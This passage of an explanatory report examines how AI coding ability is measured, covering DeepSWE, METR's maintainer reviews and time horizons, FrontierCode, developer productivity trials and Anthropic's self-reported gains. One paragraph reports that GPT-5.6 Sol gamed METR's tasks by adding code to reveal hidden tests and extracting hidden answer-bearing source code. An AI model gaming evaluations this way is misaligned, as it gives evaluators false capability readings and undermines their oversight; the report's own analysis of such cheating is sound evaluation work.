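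DeepSWE avoids many of these problems because people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch. The tasks cover 91 projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, nobody has added the solutions to the projects' public code, and each task has a hand-written checker that tests what the program does without requiring a particular design. Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark, builds training data for coding models (AI Engineer, 2026), so it benefits if developers think their models need more such data.

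| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865 | 113 |
| Projects | 12 | 41 | 91 |
| Source of tasks | Old bug reports | Old changes, with added requirements | Written from scratch |
| Source of tests | The projects | The projects, with human review | Written for the benchmark |
| High score | 80.9% by February 2026 | 80.3% on the public tasks | 74.1% in September 2026 |

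The DeepSWE score is for GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 of the benchmark and comes from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning models still have room to improve. But six of the seven models in Cognition's comparison scored between 67% and 75%. The benchmark has only 113 tasks, so differences that small are weak evidence of which model is better.

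### What maintainers reject

None of these tests check whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would want the code. In March 2026, METR published a study of this question using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

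The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes, without being told which changes were human-written. The projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. Reviewers have different tastes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model that had 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were about 24 points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Without the adjustment, the merge rates were a third to a half of the test scores.

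Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported bug. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because many of the extra ones that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in this respect.

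METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a change for only one of those tasks. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found that the tests often reject correct solutions. But METR's sample was small, and a maintainer can reject a correct solution for reasons other than correctness.

METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. But the uncertainty was large, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

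METR warned against treating the results as a limit on what AI agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the change. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. UOJ-Bench provides some evidence that feedback helps. GPT-OSS-120B did far better over ten attempts when it could see why its last repair had failed than when the attempts were independent. But that feedback came from an automatic judge. A maintainer's comments take up a person's time, so an agent that needs several rounds of them hasn't fully automated the job.

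### Grading the whole change

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept a change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers from 36 projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed the faults that would stop them from accepting a change and the qualities that would only improve it. As with the reward in Surge AI's training, a change scores zero if it has even one blocking fault. Otherwise, its score is the share of the criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

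Some of the checks are ordinary hidden tests. Others make sure that the agent hasn't edited files it should have left alone. The agent also has to write its own tests, which should fail when the benchmark runs them on the original code, because a test that passes there can't be testing the fix. A language model grades things like readability.

In one task, a C++ project prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to write a single function for printing them and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but printed the others the old way. Both methods currently send text to the same place, so a test of the program's output would not catch the mistake. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer counted this as a blocking fault, so the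 whole solution scored zero.

A contest judge would have given the change full marks. But a human reviewer could have pointed out the fault in one sentence, and the agent could probably have fixed it in a minute. FrontierCode, like METR's study, measures whether a change is acceptable without feedback from a reviewer.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger in October. On average, the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. Scores fell for every model in the comparison, but by very different amounts:

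| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to last, which makes it less likely that the company designed the new version of the benchmark to flatter its products. But Cognition still has a commercial interest in how people see coding agents, and its grading is hard for outsiders to check because it keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

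In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the highest in its comparison. The share of its changes that maintainers would accept is at least as high as this score and probably higher, because a change with no blocking faults can still lose points for quality.

An AI lab that wants to automate its research might not need to meet all of these standards. Untidy warnings hardly matter in a script that a researcher will run twice and then delete. The rejected changes in METR's study that passed the tests without fixing the bug are more worrying. Users of a website will probably notice that the bug is still there, but in an experiment the same kind of mistake could produce a plausible but wrong result, and the researchers might base their next experiment on it.

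## Measuring how long a task AI can finish

One bug may take a programmer ten minutes to fix and another two weeks, but most benchmarks count each as one task. METR's time horizon instead measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people, so a single scale can cover both a model that can barely look up a fact and one that can build software that would take a person days.

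### From a stopwatch to a curve

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), these are mostly software engineering jobs, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to write custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions while preserving everything the software already did. It takes human programmers about eight hours.

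METR starts by timing people on each task. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four people typically try each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours.

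The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

Next, METR runs the model about six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

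p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

The model's 50% time horizon is h. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the model's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

Suppose a model has h = 12 hours and b = 0.6. Every doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 12 hours. That gives an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. The same curve gives these predictions:

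| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 26% |

The curve also implies a 99% horizon of less than four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

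### From two seconds to a working week

These are some of the published 50% horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
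| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week | |

METR's original results, from March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved it to new testing software. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from less than fivefold a year to about sevenfold. The estimate for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

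The models were the same, but with the new tasks METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new suite an improvement. But the doubling time that forecasters use still depends substantially on which tasks METR includes.

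Statistical choices also affect the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. This change is small compared with the confidence intervals. The table's figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

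The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, despite working at METR. There are few very long tasks, and the time people would need for them is often a guess. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Despite this uncertainty, that forecast already looked much too conservative by early March.

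In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, its results show that its horizon is long but not how long. Contest ratings have the same problem once a model beats every human.

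METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some submissions, the model included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if the cheating runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust.

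METR responded with a new suite that includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes the suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is rougher than the one hour METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

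### How much to trust a doubling

Understanding AI compared the two-second tasks GPT-2 could complete with the roughly three-hour tasks GPT-5 could complete, measured by how long they take humans, and concluded that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder". That conclusion would make sense if every doubling of the time a task takes a human added the same amount of difficulty for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to check whether difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They let the data determine the shape of the curve. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do the 2-minute tasks can apparently do many of the 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although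 both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did.

Some of the rapid growth in horizons from minutes to half an hour may therefore reflect a quirk of the tasks. That quirk can't explain the growth since, because the newest models' horizons are far above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone indicate. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between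 two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

This makes sense, since an error that doubles every task's human time doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would change only if the error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that this could have happened if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Testing that requires data METR hasn't published.

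The wide intervals also make the chart poor evidence about which of two recent models is better, though it is still good evidence about a trend over several years. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable.

### Where contests fall on this scale

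The IOI allows five hours for three problems, or 100 minutes each. At the 2025 ICPC finals, teams of three had five hours for twelve problems, or 75 minutes of labour per problem.

METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that definition, the twelve ICPC problems are twelve short tasks, and a perfect score shouldn't count as finishing one 15-hour task. Solving all twelve is evidence of reliability, since a system needs about a 94% chance on each problem, including any resubmissions, to have an even chance of a perfect score. It is only weak evidence that the system can finish a project lasting several days, where an early decision can spoil later work.

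Even 75 minutes isn't comparable to METR's measurements, because ICPC finalists have practised this kind of problem for years. METR's contractors are skilled professionals, but most would probably take much longer on a finals problem, if they solved it at all.

Only one of 519 contestants, the winner, solved the Codeforces problem from November 2026, about 110 minutes into the round. METR's method uses only successful attempts, so if these contestants were the timed group, the task's length would be at most 110 minutes, and the 518 people who didn't solve it would not affect that figure. If METR gave the problem to contractors instead, perhaps nobody would finish within eight hours, and an expert would have to guess the length. GPT-6.2 Astra's solution could therefore count as success on a task of under two hours or on one of several days. Neither figure would indicate how well the model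 does on an ordinary engineering job of the same length.

Some models have both a contest rating and a horizon, so the two can be compared more directly. On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR measured a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and about 2 hours for o3. OpenAI gave those models contest ratings of 808 and 2724, so the horizon doubled about once every 420 rating points. At that rate, DeepSeek's R1 should have had a horizon of nearly two and a half hours, based on its rating lead over V3, but its horizon was 35 minutes.

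That expectation is somewhat unfair to R1, and not only because R1 has trouble with tools. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4o and o3 fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, while V3 was already just above that range. But R1's shortfall is too large for rating points to convert into task length at a fixed rate.

For the strongest models, contest results can't be meaningfully compared with the length of task a model can finish. According to an OpenAI researcher, the system that beat every human in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm finals used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, but METR's three figures for how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can finish differ by a factor of more than 20.

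Heuristic contests are closer to what METR means by a long task. Contestants work on one problem, and each attempt changes what they try next. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. OpenAI's second place in the ten-hour AtCoder final in 2025 is therefore better evidence about long tasks than a perfect ICPC score. But it doesn't show that the model has a ten-hour horizon, because ten hours is the time limit, and a contestant may reach a respectable score in two hours and spend the other eight improving it. To calculate a horizon, someone would have to choose a passing score and measure how long people take to reach it.

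METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but with horizons at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model can therefore have a horizon of days on one kind of work and minutes on another, so you can't infer one from the other, even if both are growing quickly.

### What changes when the work is messy

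METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and no need to talk to anyone, so they are fair to people and AI agents who have never seen them before. Most jobs aren't like that. An engineer who has worked on a project for two years knows why its odd parts were built that way, which colleague to ask, and what the team tried last time.

METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in eight hours. Someone who knows the project might finish the same job in two hours, so a model with that horizon might replace only a couple of hours of an experienced engineer's day.

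The original time-horizon study also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it graded the work on overall quality instead of using an automatic score. Similarly, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Such failures can shorten a horizon a lot. Suppose the model with the 12-hour horizon fails 15% of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password or an instruction nobody could follow. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it would have to succeed on 94% of the rest, so its 80% horizon would drop from 2.4 hours to about 29 minutes. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work at every length, no task would be short enough for a 50% success rate, so the model would have no 50% horizon.

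This matters for the most pessimistic figures, which come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). The paper calculates horizons for tasks that Google and OpenAI employees actually gave to AI, using data that Google published and data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Faisal reports that the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

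Impossible tasks could account for part of this gap, and Naam lists them among the objections to the analysis. Naam also derived the METR side of the comparison, which nobody had measured directly, from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Faisal reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, so the direction of the gap seems right even if its size is uncertain.

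Forecasts depend on whether the gap is stable. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the benchmark, and a forecaster could add that delay. But according to Naam's figures, the gap has roughly tripled since June. If that continues, the delay will not be constant.

The November update tests judgment more directly. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff graded them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

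Claude Opus 5.5's result on the evaluation-design task was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it's hard to say how fast models are improving. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

Grading by hand can also separate models that score about the same on automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Epoch's staff were judging work they knew how to do, but the tasks come from one small organisation, so a different employer might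 rank the two models differently.

### Programs that take agents weeks to write

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed, avoids the shortage of long tasks by having agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. Some of the programs contain tens of thousands of lines of code, and Epoch let agents work on their own for weeks at a time. In July 2026, the best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

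Those weeks are the agent's working time, so they can't be plotted on METR's chart, which measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually work faster than people, and a person might need months to rebuild one of the larger programs. A score of 56% on such jobs suggests that AI can complete coding tasks far longer than any in METR's 228-task suite, at least when the goal is this clear.

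The goal is also unusually clear, because the original program defines what the copy should do, much as a contest statement defines the right output for every input. Nobody has to decide which features are worth building. A lab that needed its training software rewritten in a faster language could learn a lot from MirrorCode results, but they are less informative about a research project whose team doesn't yet know what the finished program should do.

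The ten-hour limit in SWE-Marathon, the system-building tasks that Surge AI used, also applies to the agent's time, so finishing a task doesn't show that a model has a ten-hour horizon. After training, Kimi K2.7 Code completed five of the 20 tasks, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 49%.

People also learn during long projects, so a researcher should be better at the work in the third month than in the first week. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether AI models improve with experience too, by having them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. As of July, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they do. One board game is a narrow test, but learning from experience matters in research, where training runs are so expensive that there are few attempts to learn from.

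## What happens when developers use AI at work

In most benchmarks, an AI agent does a task alone. At work, a developer has to explain the task, wait for the agent, read its output and often repair it. Benchmark scores don't show whether AI still saves time once those steps are counted, so several groups have timed or surveyed developers.

### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could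 use AI. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function that splits text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

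Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the saving had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The developers predicted fairly well how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, presumably because a suggestion adds little when a developer already knows the fix.

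AI did not speed up these 16 expert programmers, even though models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 already had high contest ratings by then. But most participants used Claude, so the trial provides little evidence about how useful R1 or o3 would have been.

The study also covered only a small group of developers on unusually large projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, and the models they used are long out of date. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, though it tended to omit tests and documentation. They thought a speedup in the same setting might come soon.

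### Why the follow-up probably understates the speedup

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers across 143 projects (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
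|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The last column is 1 divided by the relative time, so 1.22 means work went 22% faster. Both results from the second trial are consistent with no effect. But METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial left out many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

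For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 10% on five of them and cuts the other five to an hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 23, a saving of 42.5%. If the developer keeps the second five out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. The coin flip doesn't correct this, because it only randomises the tasks that developers submit.

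Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

More developers than before also declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Those who refuse are likely to be the ones who expect the most from AI, so the developers who remain have smaller speedups on average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

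Some participants dropped tasks after the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the slow tasks in that group, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should, and AI looks less useful than it is.

Recorded times are also unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With AI, it needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention, and the agent finishes two hours after the start. A developer who logs the elapsed time reports no saving, despite having had 100 minutes for other work. METR judged this problem less severe than the missing tasks and people.

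In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger who writes as TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. TFD found that AI cut the time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, which makes it more plausible that they withheld the tasks where it would have helped most.

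TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the best ones in the data, which gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and doesn't present the figure as a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because the missing tasks may be very different from the observed ones. Suppose a third of the developers' work, measured in hours by hand, consisted of tasks like the 20-hour job that AI finishes in two. If AI saved 90% of the time on those and 6% on everything else, total time would fall by 34%, a speedup of about 1.5. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the trial can't put an upper limit on the speedup.

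### Speed and value

Surveys avoid the problem of participants refusing to work without AI. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The median answer to how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

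The gap exists because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the rest on work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long. But the researcher would probably never have built the website without AI, and it may barely improve the project.

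Even the figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the first trial had been too optimistic by about 40 percentage points.

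Respondents also estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. At that time, the developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI while believing they were faster. The survey covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the developers' mistake is reason enough not to take a self-reported speedup literally.

### What other companies found

The largest trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. If the tasks were the same size as before, each took about 21% less time. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. That is consistent with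 METR's first trial, in which every developer was an expert on their own project.

| Company | Method | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | Randomised trial | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed |
| Zoominfo | Company trial of GitHub Copilot | 126 engineers | Median time 20% lower |
| BNY Mellon | Survey and interviews | 2,989 responses, 11 interviews | Conflicting views on usefulness |

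The Zoominfo result appears in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), a review of company studies. The bank's study, *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and Williams, 2026), mainly examined how to measure productivity. Its interviews produced six factors, and a count of finished tasks would miss those that matter only in the long term.

Becker and colleagues also object that a task count can rise when the work hasn't changed, because a developer can split one job into three or write longer code that does the same thing. In their own trial, developers fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, so splitting a job afterwards couldn't affect the result.

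A better-known figure, that developers finish 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot, comes from an experiment in which they wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript. The task was short and self-contained, and it was complete when the code passed automatic tests. Of all these studies, this one used the task most like a contest problem and found the largest time saving.

METR says that most of the relevant experiments other than its own used data from 2024 or earlier, before agents could do much by themselves. The studies are also hard to combine. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 productivity indicators, of which a typical study uses five. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple, universal answer.

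### Anthropic's figures about itself

Developers at AI labs matter most for forecasts of automated AI research. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. A headline on the Brazilian site TecStudio, *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), presents this increase in code as 45 times the productivity.

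That is a mistake, because both figures are counts of code. The first is Claude's share of all contributions, and the second is the ratio of daily code volume per engineer between two periods. Neither measures whether the code was needed. Developers can also write more code without finishing sooner. In METR's first trial, they wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected task time when they could use AI, but they took longer to finish.

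If AI writes 90% of the code, that would imply a tenfold gain if engineers wrote as much by hand as before and every line were equally useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the real gain at that share would probably be less than twofold, since AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. Maintainers also reject many AI-written changes in review, even when the changes pass automatic tests.

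Anthropic's earlier figures also suggest that code volume overstates gains in output. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, while staff estimated that their output had risen fourfold. Human review had become the bottleneck. If the June figure and the later one were measured the same way, code volume per engineer grew more than fivefold in a few months, and it's very hard to believe that research output grew as much.

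Even the fourfold estimate is doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises it and argues that better measurements would be difficult but feasible. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and studied their use of its coding agent, but its surveys for two later models had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

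Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. This is closer to what a forecaster wants because it covers research as well as code. However, Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the estimate depends on how well Claude judges who led a project. The share also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the work. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without finishing them sooner than a person would, or it could lead mainly the least important ones.

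Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this as one of three measures, alongside the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three.

Anthropic tested research judgment more directly in an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That increase is modest compared with the rise in code volume, although a rate that starts at 51% can't double.

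### An outside estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR has since tried to measure the overall effect. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

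METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. That is a large effect, but far smaller than a factor of 45.

The estimate is also uncertain. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index consists of benchmarks, so it measures progress on well-specified tasks and may miss the messier parts of research. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers.

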